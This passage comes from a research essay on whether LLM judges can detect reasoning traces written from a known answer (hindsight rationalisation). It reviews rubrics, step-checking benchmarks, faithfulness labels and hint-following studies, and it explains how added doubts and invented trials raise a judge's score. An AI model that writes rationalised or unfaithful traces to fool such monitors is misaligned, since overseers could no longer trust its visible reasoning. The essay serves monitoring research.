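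These scales are meant to help people monitor a model, and they suit that purpose better than selecting training data. Under the instructions, a trace gets full coverage if the model answers a multiple-choice question and writes that it picked an option at random. A monitor can learn exactly what happened from this trace, but a student trained on it would learn to guess.

The word "needed" causes a similar difficulty. A strong model that recognises 12 immediately may need almost no reasoning, so a one-line trace could cover everything it did, but the student may need the whole factor search. For training data, a more useful criterion is whether the trace contains the steps a solver of the student's ability would need. The judge's prompt would have to describe that ability.

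Legibility has even less to do with hindsight. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish a model's mean legibility score on a 0–4 scale, using a grader they have calibrated against human ratings. The scale measures whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the reasoning without outside help. The hindsight trace for the quadratic would score very well, since anyone who knows some algebra can follow "144 − 60 − 84 = 0". Calibrating a hindsight judge against human ratings would also be risky, because the people in Bhambri and colleagues' study preferred the traces that taught students least.

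### Working backward from the goal

A trace can state its conclusion in the first line and still be good reasoning if the question supplied that conclusion. For example, to prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for positive a and b, a solver may start with this inequality, rearrange it to (√a − √b)² ≥ 0, observe that a square is never negative, and then reverse the steps to obtain a proof.

The distinction is between the goal and the answer, which coincide in a proof. In the quadratic, the goal is a positive number that satisfies the equation, and the answer is 12. A solver working backward from the goal can reason that factoring the equation would reveal its roots, and so look for factors using only what the question supplies. But a solver who starts from 12, concludes that the other factor must be x + 7, and presents the factorisation as a discovery has used information that wasn't in the question.

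A judge therefore needs the question to apply this criterion, and it should check whether the starting point of any backward step appears there. Multiple-choice questions include the options, so working backward from each of them is legitimate, but a trace that tests only the correct option and stops has given no reason for choosing it.

A rubric by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DESIGNER*, shows how easily the two get confused. Their project writes exam questions from existing documents, and they used a small Qwen3 model to score 6.5 billion web texts for signs of reasoning. A text started at 0 and gained one point for each of the following:

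- any reasoning at all
- explicit subgoals, such as "First, we need to find ..."
- verification of the writer's own work
- backtracking from a path that failed
- backward chaining, which means starting from the goal and working back

They kept texts that scored 3 or more. One of the sample phrases for backward chaining begins "To determine ..., I know the result". This is normal in a proof, but in a trace that is supposed to find an unknown value, it strongly suggests that the writer already knew the answer. It would still earn a point under the rubric.

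This would be a flaw if a developer borrowed the scale to filter reasoning traces. The judge receives a single block of text with no separate question, so it cannot check where the "result" came from. Liu and colleagues' own use of the scale doesn't have this problem, because they were choosing source material for exam questions, and a worked solution with a known result can be excellent for that.

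### Changes of mind

Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that expressions of doubt are useful in a trace, so a developer might want a judge to prefer traces that contain them. But the judge might then reward words such as "wait" even when the teacher had nothing to reconsider.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a study of whether models have sudden insights partway through a problem, uses a stricter definition. A trace was labelled as containing a change of mind only if it included an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and materially revised the earlier plan, such as by rejecting a hypothesis, choosing a new candidate or switching method. Hedges like "maybe" and "let's be careful" did not qualify unless a correction followed, and neither did lists of untried methods.

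To apply the rule, a program first searched each trace for cue words and marked it "false" if it found none. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then judged the rest and had to return short excerpts from before and after the first cue, along with its confidence. If the reply was malformed or uncertain, the trace was also marked "false". Asking for excerpts is worth copying because it lets a person check the verdict without rereading the trace.

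The judge and the human annotators had slightly different instructions. The judge could count a new candidate as a material revision, whereas the humans were told to look for a real switch of strategy and ignore small fixes. The judge matched the human majority on 90% of the 20 examples, but that is too few examples to show whether the difference in wording mattered.

The researchers also cut each trace to 4,096 characters before judging it. They lost little by doing so because their models wrote short solutions, limited to 750 tokens for mathematics. The early-answer traces in Lee and colleagues' study ran to roughly 21,000 characters. A judge with the same limit would read less than a fifth of such a trace, so it could detect an early answer but not check whether a derivation followed.

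About 6% of traces contained a change of mind, and those traces were usually less accurate than the others. The models were small and the judge is now old, so the rate may not hold for current teachers. Even so, the result is a reason not to require a change of mind in every trace, since a solver who chooses a suitable method and carries it out correctly has nothing to retract.

### Scoring the quadratic example

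A rubric for the quadratic can combine these points. In the one below, written for illustration, the judge sees the question and the trace but no reference answer, and awards one point for each statement that holds. It scores the factor search, the original hindsight trace and this version of the hindsight trace with invented doubts:

"This one needs care. Maybe x = 9? That gives 81 − 45 − 84 = −48, so no. Perhaps x = 20? That gives 400 − 100 − 84 = 216, so no. Wait, let me reconsider. What about x = 12? 144 − 60 − 84 = 0. Let me double-check: 12 × 7 = 84. Yes, the answer is 12."

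| Statement | Factor search | Hindsight | Hindsight with doubts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Support:** at least one step that bears on the answer comes before the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reasons:** the trace gives a reason for each method or value it relies on, unless the method is standard for this kind of question | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Derivation:** the answer comes out of a calculation or a directed search, and the trace does more than confirm it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
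| **Alternatives:** if the method involves trying candidates, the trace considers others and shows why they fail | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Independence:** the trace does not refer to an answer, hint or solution that is absent from the question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Continuity:** each calculation follows from the question or earlier lines, with nothing omitted except routine arithmetic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **2** | **4** |

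The doubts double the hindsight trace's score. It now passes on support, because the failed trials come before 12 and their results have opposite signs, which places a root between 9 and 20. It also passes on alternatives. It still fails on reasons, because nothing explains why the writer tried 9, 20 or 12, and on derivation, because neither failed trial leads to the next. A lenient judge might count the three trials as a search and give the trace 5.

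The rule on changes of mind would not reliably expose this trace either. "Wait, let me reconsider" is an explicit cue, and moving from 20 to 12 introduces a new candidate, which GPT-4o was instructed to count as a material revision. Under the human annotators' instructions, this would not count as a change of mind, because the solver substitutes numbers from start to finish. The rule would work better against doubts that change nothing, such as when the solver says "wait, let me think" and then proposes 12 as the only candidate.

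On Liu and colleagues' scale, the trace with doubts can score higher than the honest one. The honest trace, a factor search, gets one point for reasoning and one for its subgoal of finding two suitable numbers, for a total of 2. The trace with doubts gets one point each for reasoning, its double-check and apparent backtracking, for a total of 3, which passes their cut-off. A judge could reasonably score either trace a point higher or lower. But a scale that counts kinds of behaviour gives a writer credit for including each kind, whether or not it contributed to the answer.

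The invented search would be much better with one more sentence, explaining that the expression is negative at 9 and positive at 20, so the next value to try is between them. A student could use that method on other equations, even if the teacher had 12 in its prompt all along. A developer has to decide whether the judge should catch traces written from a known answer or traces that don't help a solver who lacks the answer. The second target seems more relevant for training, and it is the one a judge can assess from the text.

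### From scores to decisions

A judge filter keeps a trace if its score s is at least a threshold τ. The detection rate is the probability that s < τ for a bad trace, and the false positive rate is the probability that s < τ for a good one. Raising τ never lowers either rate, so a stricter filter that catches more hindsight rationalisation will usually also discard more sound reasoning.

With a threshold of 4 in the example, the filter discards the plain hindsight trace and keeps the one with doubts. A threshold of 5 would discard both, but also some honest traces. For example, a solver might write "probably 12, but let me work it out" and then report only that the quadratic formula gives 12. That trace loses the points for support and continuity and scores 4, the same as the trace with doubts, so no threshold on the total can separate the two.

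The totals are the same because adding up points lets a strength make up for a weakness. A developer can prevent this by making some criteria compulsory, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did when they required both a cue and a revision. If the point for reasons is compulsory, the filter keeps the brief but honest trace and discards the one with doubts. But if the judge wrongly fails a good trace on that criterion, the filter discards that trace too.

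In an example from Peng and colleagues, the judge gave a trace 3.0 out of 5 for self-contained derivation even though it contained the heading "Identify Key Themes from the Provided Response". The heading is decisive evidence that the writer had been given the answer, but a filter with a threshold of 3 would keep the trace. A separate yes-or-no check for such references would catch it with little extra effort.

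Pairwise grading has no natural threshold. Comparing every pair among n traces takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, so ten traces need 45. A common way to turn the results into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each trace i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that the judge prefers i to j at

1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Only differences between strengths matter, so the model can rank the traces but cannot be used to tell whether any of them is good enough. A developer who wants a cut-off can include a barely acceptable reference trace and keep the traces that beat it, though each question would need its own reference. No cut-off is necessary for choosing the best of a few attempts. In one of Peng and colleagues' baselines, for example, Qwen3-Max-Preview wrote three answer-blind responses to each question and then picked the best.

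Finally, a filter needs a rule for doubtful or malformed verdicts. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro treated them as "no change of mind" because they preferred to undercount a rare event. A developer who copies that default when filtering for hindsight would count every uncertain case as "no hindsight" and keep it in the training set. Discarding uncertain cases is probably safer when traces are easy to replace, but on hard problems with few successful traces it could remove the examples the student most needs.

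## How well do judges find faulty or missing steps?

The derivation and continuity criteria in the rubric for the quadratic require a judge to notice when a step is missing or doesn't follow from the lines before it. Researchers can measure this skill separately from hindsight by introducing faults at known places in sound solutions.

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) used 450 solutions from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people had labelled every step. The chosen solutions had only correct steps and a median length of 13 steps. In each one, a language model rewrote a single step so that it still sounded natural but no longer followed. For example, "5! = 120" might become "4! = 24", or "add 19x" might become "subtract 19x". The altered step always came between 30% and 90% of the way through, so a judge could not succeed by reading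 only the beginning and end.

The judges were three models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.1. In the first test, a judge read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, it read the whole solution and gave the position of the first step that didn't follow, or reported that there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tests on the undamaged solutions to measure false positives. All figures below are percentages.

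| Judge | Single step: detection rate | Single step: false positive rate | Whole solution: detection rate | Whole solution: false positive rate | Whole solution: exact step found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 49.3 | 55.8 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 40.4 | 68.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught more altered steps than any other judge in the first test, but it also rejected almost three in ten sound ones. o4-mini was the better judge because it caught nearly as many altered steps and rejected about a third as many sound ones.

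The judges flagged 40% to 55% of flawless solutions when assessing them whole. A judge has more chances to wrongly flag a step in a longer text. If o4-mini wrongly flagged each sound step with an independent probability of 10.4%, it would flag 1 − 0.896¹³, or about 76%, of flawless 13-step solutions. The actual rate was lower, but a reasoning trace can have a hundred steps or more.

These false alarms also inflate the detection rates, because a judge can flag a damaged solution for the wrong reason. o4-mini flagged 94.2% of the damaged solutions but found the exact step in only 68.0%. When the judges named the wrong step, it tended to be too early in the solution. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stopped at the first suspicious line.

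The prompts may have caused some of the false alarms. The prompts printed in the paper for these two tests have no separate place for the problem statement. If the judges never saw the problem, a step that used one of its conditions could reasonably have looked unsupported. Each test also used only one prompt, so better wording might improve the results.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces contain a faulty step. At o4-mini's rates for whole solutions, a filter would discard 94 of the faulty traces and 364 of the 900 sound ones. About 1% of the remaining traces would be faulty, but four in five of the discarded traces would be sound.

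The judges missed some kinds of error more often than others. o4-mini caught 93% to 95% of the alterations that changed only a number or an operator, but only 81% of the 37 that moderately reworded the step. The altered steps that it accepted had fewer mathematical symbols and more procedural words, such as "let" and "substitute". This could make hindsight harder to detect, because solvers often use those words to introduce a choice, as in "let x = 12".

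### Missing steps

In a second experiment, Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution. In a 13-step solution, the middle contains eight steps, so deleting 70% removes six and leaves seven, including the ending. The judges scored completeness from 0 to 4 on the coverage scale described earlier. The table gives the mean scores.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
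|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Even with 70% of the middle steps deleted, the mean scores stayed near 3, the score for a solution that has "most, but not all" of the relevant steps. A filter with a threshold of 3 would keep between 57% and 75% of these solutions, depending on the judge. Raising the threshold would not help much, because the judges were also poor at ranking solutions by completeness. The correlation between their scores and the reference scores was at most 0.33 at every level of deletion.

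The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was given the original solution and a list of the deleted steps, and which was also one of the judges. Mittal and Arike argue that this gave it little advantage, since o4-mini's mean score was closer to the reference at every level of deletion. But no person checked the reference scores, so the exact size of the overestimate is uncertain. The judges' own scores still show leniency, because each judge's mean fell by less than one point between the lightest and heaviest deletions, although a typical solution went from missing one step to missing almost half.

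Some of this leniency may be reasonable, because a randomly deleted step may be routine arithmetic that any reader can fill in. But a strong judge can also fill in steps that a student can't, such as the search through the factor pairs in the quadratic.

### Natural errors and newer judges

Errors that models make by themselves can be harder to find than planted ones. *ProcessBench* (2024), an early test of whether judges can find such errors, has 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Checking only the final answer can miss many of these errors. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing a wrong step rose from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad set. These solutions came from models that are now old.

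Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, relied on an earlier one or lacked sufficient support. The main score is balanced F1,

2ds / (d + s),

where d is the detection rate and s is the share of sound steps that the judge passes. Random guessing with equal odds gives 50%, and a judge that passes everything gets 0.

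GPT-4.1 scored 24.7%, o4-mini 68.1% and GPT-5 85.8%. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 caught about 14% of the wrong steps and o4-mini about 52%, while both passed more than 97% of the sound ones. In C2-Faith's single-step test, the same two models caught 82.7% and 92.0% of the planted errors. Harder problems probably explain much of the difference. Pandit and colleagues also warn that planted errors may not resemble natural ones. They direct this criticism at PRMBench, which, like C2-Faith, adds errors to PRM800K solutions.

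*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran newer judges on the same 200 solutions. The false positive rates below are calculated from its published figures.

| Judge | Detection rate (%) | False positive rate (%) | Balanced F1 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8 | 15.0 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5 | 10.1 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4 | 11.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5 | 9.7 | 69.5 |
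| GLM-5.2 | 55.5 | 7.5 | 69.4 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, after debate | 78.6 | 13.6 | 82.3 |

These are large gains over GPT-4.1, but they do not show progress since GPT-5. With the original prompt from *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3%, about the same as GPT-5.

The last row shows that several readings by a cheap judge can beat one reading by an expensive one. Individual copies of gpt-oss-120b caught 52% to 55% of the wrong steps. Pooling all their objections raised this to 74.1%, and having the copies debate them raised it to 78.6%. A majority vote caught 52.4%, because the copies rarely objected to the same step. At list prices, the debate cost $12.35 for all 200 solutions, and a single reading by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $79.13.

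But the solutions in *Hard2Verify* are finished write-ups averaging about 2,000 tokens, much shorter and tidier than most reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues also used DeltaBench, which contains long traces from the reasoning models QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. On 1,226 of them, GPT-5.4 flagged 62.5% of the sections that people had marked as bad and 38.9% of the others, for a balanced F1 of 61.8%. The human labels combine wrong sections with merely unhelpful ones, so a judge that looked only for errors would score lower for passing sections that were correct but unhelpful. Even so, the result is poor for text that closely resembles what developers need to filter.

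Newer judges also differ greatly in strictness. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts grade 888 university-level proofs written by models, after removing proofs that were easy to judge. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs and 21.1% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% of the invalid proofs and 3.6% of the valid ones.

GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 73.3% to 55.1% when a rejection counted only if its explanation also matched the experts' analysis. Almost all of its rejections of valid proofs came from excessive strictness, often about conventional omissions or notation. Most of the invalid proofs it accepted had reasoning faults, a category that includes unjustified leaps and circular arguments. These mistakes are especially relevant to hindsight because a stricter judge could discard more of the concise, honest traces and still miss arguments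 that assume their own conclusion.

Specialised training can make a judge less likely to accept invalid proofs and to reject valid ones. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on expert annotations, ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it rejected 85.0% of the invalid proofs and 20.6% of the valid ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 80.0% and 36.8%. The sample is small and the proofs resemble those used in training, so the advantage may not extend to other kinds of trace.

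Judges have also become better at finding and explaining errors. At the hardest level of *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a judge must show where and how an incorrect proof fails. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.24 out of 1, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.75. But *CatchBench* (2026) tested judges on records of tasks that AI agents had failed, and even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 missed the decisive mistake about half the time. The judges saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence.

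A judge can explain its verdict on a step without having checked the step. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, examined mistakes by Qwen3-8B and found that its explanations often seemed to justify a verdict it had already reached. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the judge accepted this without redoing the arithmetic. The researchers could make the judge stricter by changing its internal activity, but applying the same change everywhere also made it reject more sound solutions. Qwen3-8B is a small model, so stronger judges may rationalise their verdicts less often.

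### Why valid steps do not rule out hindsight

Checking steps helps with some hindsight traces. A competent step checker should catch the jump in the *STaR* trace that argued for an airport and then concluded "train station". It should also catch a calculation that a teacher model invents to reach an answer it can't derive.

But every step in a hindsight trace can be valid, as in the one for the quadratic. A perfect step checker would pass both that trace and the factor search.

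The checker tests whether the question and the earlier lines justify each step, but not whether a solver who had only that information would have a reason to choose it. Trying a number is never a logical error, so "consider x = 12" passes.

A stricter check could require every step to follow directly from the earlier ones, as the single-step prompt in C2-Faith does. A judge that applied this literally would reject "consider x = 12", but it would also reject honest guesses, new variables and case splits. Looking for missing steps is closer to detecting hindsight, but the hindsight trace's argument that 12 is a root has no gap. The trace lacks the search that would have led to 12, which the argument doesn't need.

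Judges prompted to look for weaknesses in general can find some of these faults. Wang and colleagues had a panel of judges assess 1,920 traces that the model Nemotron 3 Super wrote for a 2026 mathematics competition. The panel reported 3,384 defects, including 23 answers asserted without a derivation and 25 circular checks. Nemotron was not given the answers, so hindsight rationalisation should have been rare. Nobody checked the panel's verdicts against human labels, so the number of such faults it missed is unknown.

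The panel also flagged 505 of the 1,536 traces that reached the correct answer. Discarding them all would remove a third of the correct-answer traces, many of them probably for faults unrelated to hindsight. Such a check can reject an honest solver's trace over a small arithmetic slip. It can also miss hindsight when a teacher copies 12 from its prompt and substitutes it correctly.

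## Can a judge tell that a trace was written from a known answer?

The direct test is to mix answer-blind and answer-conditioned traces for the same questions, have a judge sort them, and compare its verdicts with the log of prompts. Peng and colleagues came close when they had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score 500 examples from each of four trace-generation methods, but the teacher could see the answer in all four.

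The neutral prompt gave the teacher the question and answer and asked for reasoning that connected them. The suppression prompt added an instruction, repeated three times, not to state or hint at the solution in the explanation. In the skeleton method, the teacher first wrote a numbered plan of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5", and then wrote the trace from that plan. Ordinary models often broke this format or included details of the answer in the plan, so the distilled skeleton method used a teacher fine-tuned on good examples of the skeleton method.

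The judges scored each trace out of 5 for derivation, where higher is better, and for dependence, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 gave these scores:

| Method | Derivation: mean | Derivation: variance | Dependence: mean | Dependence: variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 4.375 | 0.890 | 3.563 | 1.217 |
| Suppression | 4.439 | 0.929 | 3.592 | 1.028 |
| Skeleton | 4.615 | 0.492 | 3.448 | 0.776 |
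| Distilled skeleton | 4.744 | 0.263 | 2.698 | 0.684 |

GPT-5.4 gave these:

| Method | Derivation: mean | Derivation: variance | Dependence: mean | Dependence: variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 3.580 | 1.458 | 4.480 | 0.919 |
| Suppression | 3.690 | 1.529 | 4.380 | 1.208 |
| Skeleton | 4.113 | 0.768 | 4.155 | 1.445 |
| Distilled skeleton | 4.410 | 0.366 | 3.040 | 1.312 |

Both judges rank the distilled skeleton method best on both scales. On dependence, it beats the neutral prompt by 0.865 points with Opus as the judge and by 1.440 with GPT-5.4. Chance cannot explain gaps this large, because their standard errors are only about 0.06 and 0.07. These standard errors are rough estimates from the formula √((v₁ + v₂)/500), where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two methods' scores.

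The scores don't clearly show whether telling the teacher to hide the answer helps. Opus scored the suppression traces as 0.029 points more answer-driven than the neutral ones (standard error 0.067), while GPT-5.4 scored them as 0.100 points less answer-driven (standard error 0.065). Neither difference is large enough relative to its standard error to be good evidence of an effect. If all four methods used the same questions, comparing scores question by question could detect a smaller effect, but that would require the individual scores.

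GPT-5.4 also scored the traces much more harshly than Opus did. Its mean dependence score for the neutral traces was 0.917 points higher than Opus's, and it scored even the skeleton traces as more answer-driven (4.155) than Opus scored the neutral ones (3.563). A developer who tuned a threshold on one judge and then used it with the other would keep a very different set of traces.

### What the scores leave open

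These results don't give a detection rate for hindsight, because the tables include no scores for answer-blind traces. Peng and colleagues had already generated some for their other measurements, so adding the comparison would have taken little extra work. Without it, the dependence score of 2.698 that Opus gave the distilled skeleton method is hard to interpret. If answer-blind traces averaged 2.6, the judge could barely tell the two apart, but if they averaged 1.4, it could still detect the hindsight. The average for answer-blind traces could well be above the minimum, because a sound derivation ends at the answer the judge is shown.

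The scores also measure how a trace reads, and the skeleton method's prompt tells the teacher to justify strong claims so that "the trace reads as derivation rather than quotation". A high derivation score may show only that the teacher followed this instruction.

One of the paper's examples shows how well that can work. A user asked why teenage girls become fixated on the private lives of women footballers, and then asked about "shipping", which means imagining two people as a couple. The neutral trace, which referred openly to the "Provided Response", scored 3.0 for derivation, and the suppression trace scored 3.5. Both skeleton traces scored the full 5.0. The writer of the distilled one had the whole answer in the prompt, but referred back to the earlier conversation and observed that the user was now "zooming in on the shipping aspect", as a writer without the answer might do.

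Few of the distilled skeleton traces scored low for derivation, although the teacher saw the answer every time. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of scores at least k points below their mean to at most v/(v + k²), where v is the variance. It implies that at most 8% of these traces scored 3 or lower with Opus as the judge, and at most 16% with GPT-5.4. A filter that discarded everything at or below 3 would therefore keep at least 84% of them under either judge, so it would fail to detect that they were written from a known answer. The filter might still help select good training text, because the four methods' students ranked in the same order on ArenaHard, a test made of difficult user requests, as the methods did on the judges' derivation scores.

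The dependence scores separate the methods more clearly, but mostly on average. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, Opus would give a randomly chosen neutral trace a higher dependence score than a randomly chosen distilled skeleton trace about 73% of the time, and GPT-5.4 would do so about 83% of the time. Scores on a five-point scale are only loosely bell-shaped, so these figures are rough. But they show why a judge can reliably rank two methods from 500 examples and still make many mistakes when filtering individual traces.

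### Scoring a judge against human labels

Measuring those mistakes requires labelled traces. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,183 traces from four models, on questions covering logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful. They judged 389 (33%) to be unfaithful. About 42% of these showed post-hoc reasoning, which the study defines as steps constructed to rationalise a predetermined answer. Nearly all the other unfaithful traces had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps.

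A correctness filter would have missed many of the unfaithful traces, since 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers received that label.

A language model then judged each trace from the question, the trace and the answer. The table gives its F1 score,

2pd / (p + d),

where d is the detection rate and p is the share of flagged traces that the annotators had also called unfaithful.

| Model that wrote the traces | Logic | Misconceptions | Algebra | Biomedicine |
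|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 52.6 | 54.5 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7 | 50.9 | 41.6 | 42.5 |

In 14 of the 16 cells, this judge did better than one that looked for errors in individual steps. That supports treating hindsight and faulty steps as separate problems to detect.

Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models write more deceptively plausible traces, which are harder to judge. The scores only partly support this, because F1 also falls when unfaithful traces are rarer, as they were for the two stronger models. Random guessing had an average F1 of about 40 on the Llama and Qwen traces, but only 26 on those from GPT-4o-mini and 23 on those from Gemini. Cohen's kappa is a better guide because it corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 100 is perfect agreement).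 On logic questions, the judge's kappa was 58.8 for GPT-4o-mini, higher than for either weaker model, and 30.0 for Gemini. Gemini's traces were also the hardest to judge on algebra, so the conclusion holds better for Gemini than for GPT-4o-mini.

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so Shen and colleagues had annotators label traces by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness, and they gave the judge nearly the same definitions. The scores therefore measure how often the judge agrees with two people who read the same text with similar instructions. If a trace was written from a known answer but shows no visible signs of hindsight, the judge and the annotators may all call it faithful, and the judge's verdict would be scored as correct.

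Agreement between the two annotators looks very high, with kappa between 81.0 and 97.2. They reached it after discussing their disagreements, checking each other's labels and discarding cases they could not resolve, so two people working independently would probably agree less.

Some of the labels are debatable. Asked what "coma" originally stood for, a model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it never stood for a phrase, and chose the matching option. The annotators marked this as overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, though the trace doesn't seem to overturn anything. In another example, a model discussed several options about an ethnic group that loves dancing before choosing one that named the Irish. The stated reason for the label was that it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

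The signs also depend on the question having several options. Two of the signs, arguing at length for the chosen option and analysing the rejected ones little or not at all, account for about two-thirds of the post-hoc labels. A trace that solves x² − 5x − 84 = 0 has no list of options, so a judge that did well on this benchmark might do much worse on numerical problems.

Whether a trace is faithful is also a separate question from whether the model was given the answer. The models in this benchmark were not given the answers, but the annotators still found post-hoc reasoning in about 160 traces, or 14%. They may have been right, since a model can settle on an option early and argue for it. But for a developer who wants to identify traces written with the answer in the prompt, all 160 would be false alarms. A trace can also be faithful when the model was given the answer. If a trace begins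 "the supplied answer is 12, so I will check that it works", and that is what the model did, the trace is faithful, but a student should not learn from it.

### Traces that followed a hint

Changing the prompt gives firmer evidence that a hint influenced an answer than reading the trace does. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave twelve open-weight models 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. He kept the 10,276 traces in which the model had switched to the hinted answer, so the hint probably affected most of these answers. He then used three automatic classifiers to label whether each trace acknowledged the hint as a factor.

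A search for telltale phrases found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of traces. Adding a panel of three language models to decide the cases the search missed raised the figure to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone gave 69.7%. The choice of classifier also changed how the twelve models ranked by how often they acknowledged hints. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first according to the search and panel, but seventh according to Sonnet.

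Acknowledgement rates differed most for hints that invited sycophancy, such as a professor's suggestion. The rate was 97.3% according to the search and panel and 53.9% according to Sonnet. Of 2,034 traces with this kind of hint, 883 were counted as acknowledgements only by the search and panel, and two only by Sonnet. In a typical disputed trace, the model noted that the professor had suggested B, worked through the chemistry, and reported that it also arrived at B. The phrase search counted this as an acknowledgement. Sonnet did not, because it treated the chemistry as an independent route to the answer. But the model had chosen a different answer before it saw the suggestion, so the independence is doubtful.

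Sonnet had to decide whether each trace gave the hint as a reason, not whether the hint influenced the answer, so it would be unfair to call these 883 traces missed detections. Young also points out that no classifier can settle from the visible text whether the model relied on the hint. But the disputed traces do show that a worked argument can look independent to a judge when the answer has changed with the prompt.

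### A better test

None of these three studies reports how well a judge can tell answer-blind traces from answer-conditioned ones. The data from Lee and colleagues' experiment would suit such a test, because they include 935 problems with one trace of each kind from the same model. A judge could label all 1,870 traces in random order.

A judge needs to score well above 50% to improve on a simple program that flags every trace stating its final answer within the first 5% of the text. From the rates that Lee and colleagues report, the program would catch 41.9% of the answer-conditioned traces and wrongly flag 13.3% of the answer-blind ones, so it would be right 64.3% of the time on an equal mix of the two.

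The test would also need to control for length, because the answer-conditioned traces were about a quarter shorter. A judge could score well by relying on length instead of recognising hindsight, and would then fail on a teacher whose traces did not differ in length. Adding traces from a neutral prompt and from the distilled skeleton method would also help, since these are the most likely to get past the judge.

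### The limit on any reader

Even a perfect judge would make mistakes in such a test, because a teacher with the answer and a teacher without it sometimes write the same text. For a given question, let p(r) be the probability that the teacher writes trace r without the answer, and q(r) the probability that it writes r with the answer. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

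TV = ½ Σᵣ |p(r) − q(r)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no traces in common. For any judge with detection rate d and false positive rate f,

d − f ≤ TV,

and if half of the traces are of each kind, the judge's accuracy cannot exceed ½(1 + TV). The best possible judge reaches this limit by flagging a trace whenever q(r) is greater than p(r).

Suppose, for illustration, that a teacher writes only three traces for the quadratic, with these frequencies:

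| Trace | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Searches the factor pairs | 60% | 30% |
| Uses the quadratic formula | 30% | 20% |
| Begins "consider x = 12" | 10% | 50% |

The distance is ½(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.4, so no judge can be right more than 70% of the time. The best judge flags only the traces that begin "consider x = 12", which catches half of the answer-conditioned traces and wrongly flags a tenth of the answer-blind ones. The other half are word for word the same as answer-blind traces, so improving the judge or its prompt won't help it tell the two apart.

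For real teachers, the distance is unknown. The early-answer rule gives a lower bound for Qwen3-8B: its detection rate exceeds its false positive rate by 28.6 points, so the average distance must be at least that large. A judge's failure gives no upper bound, because a better judge might find differences that it missed. The better judge would also need to know how the particular teacher writes without the answer. For example, opening with a guess is strong evidence of hindsight if the teacher never does so without the answer, but weak evidence if it often does.

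A collection of traces is much easier to identify than a single trace. Among 100 traces from Qwen3-8B, the early-answer rule should flag about 42 if the prompts contained the answer and a request to reach it, and about 13 if they did not. The standard deviations of these counts are about five and three traces, so a developer could tell the two collections apart almost every time without being sure about any one trace. The developer would need a comparison sample from the same teacher on similar problems.

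### Can hindsight do harm if nobody can detect it?

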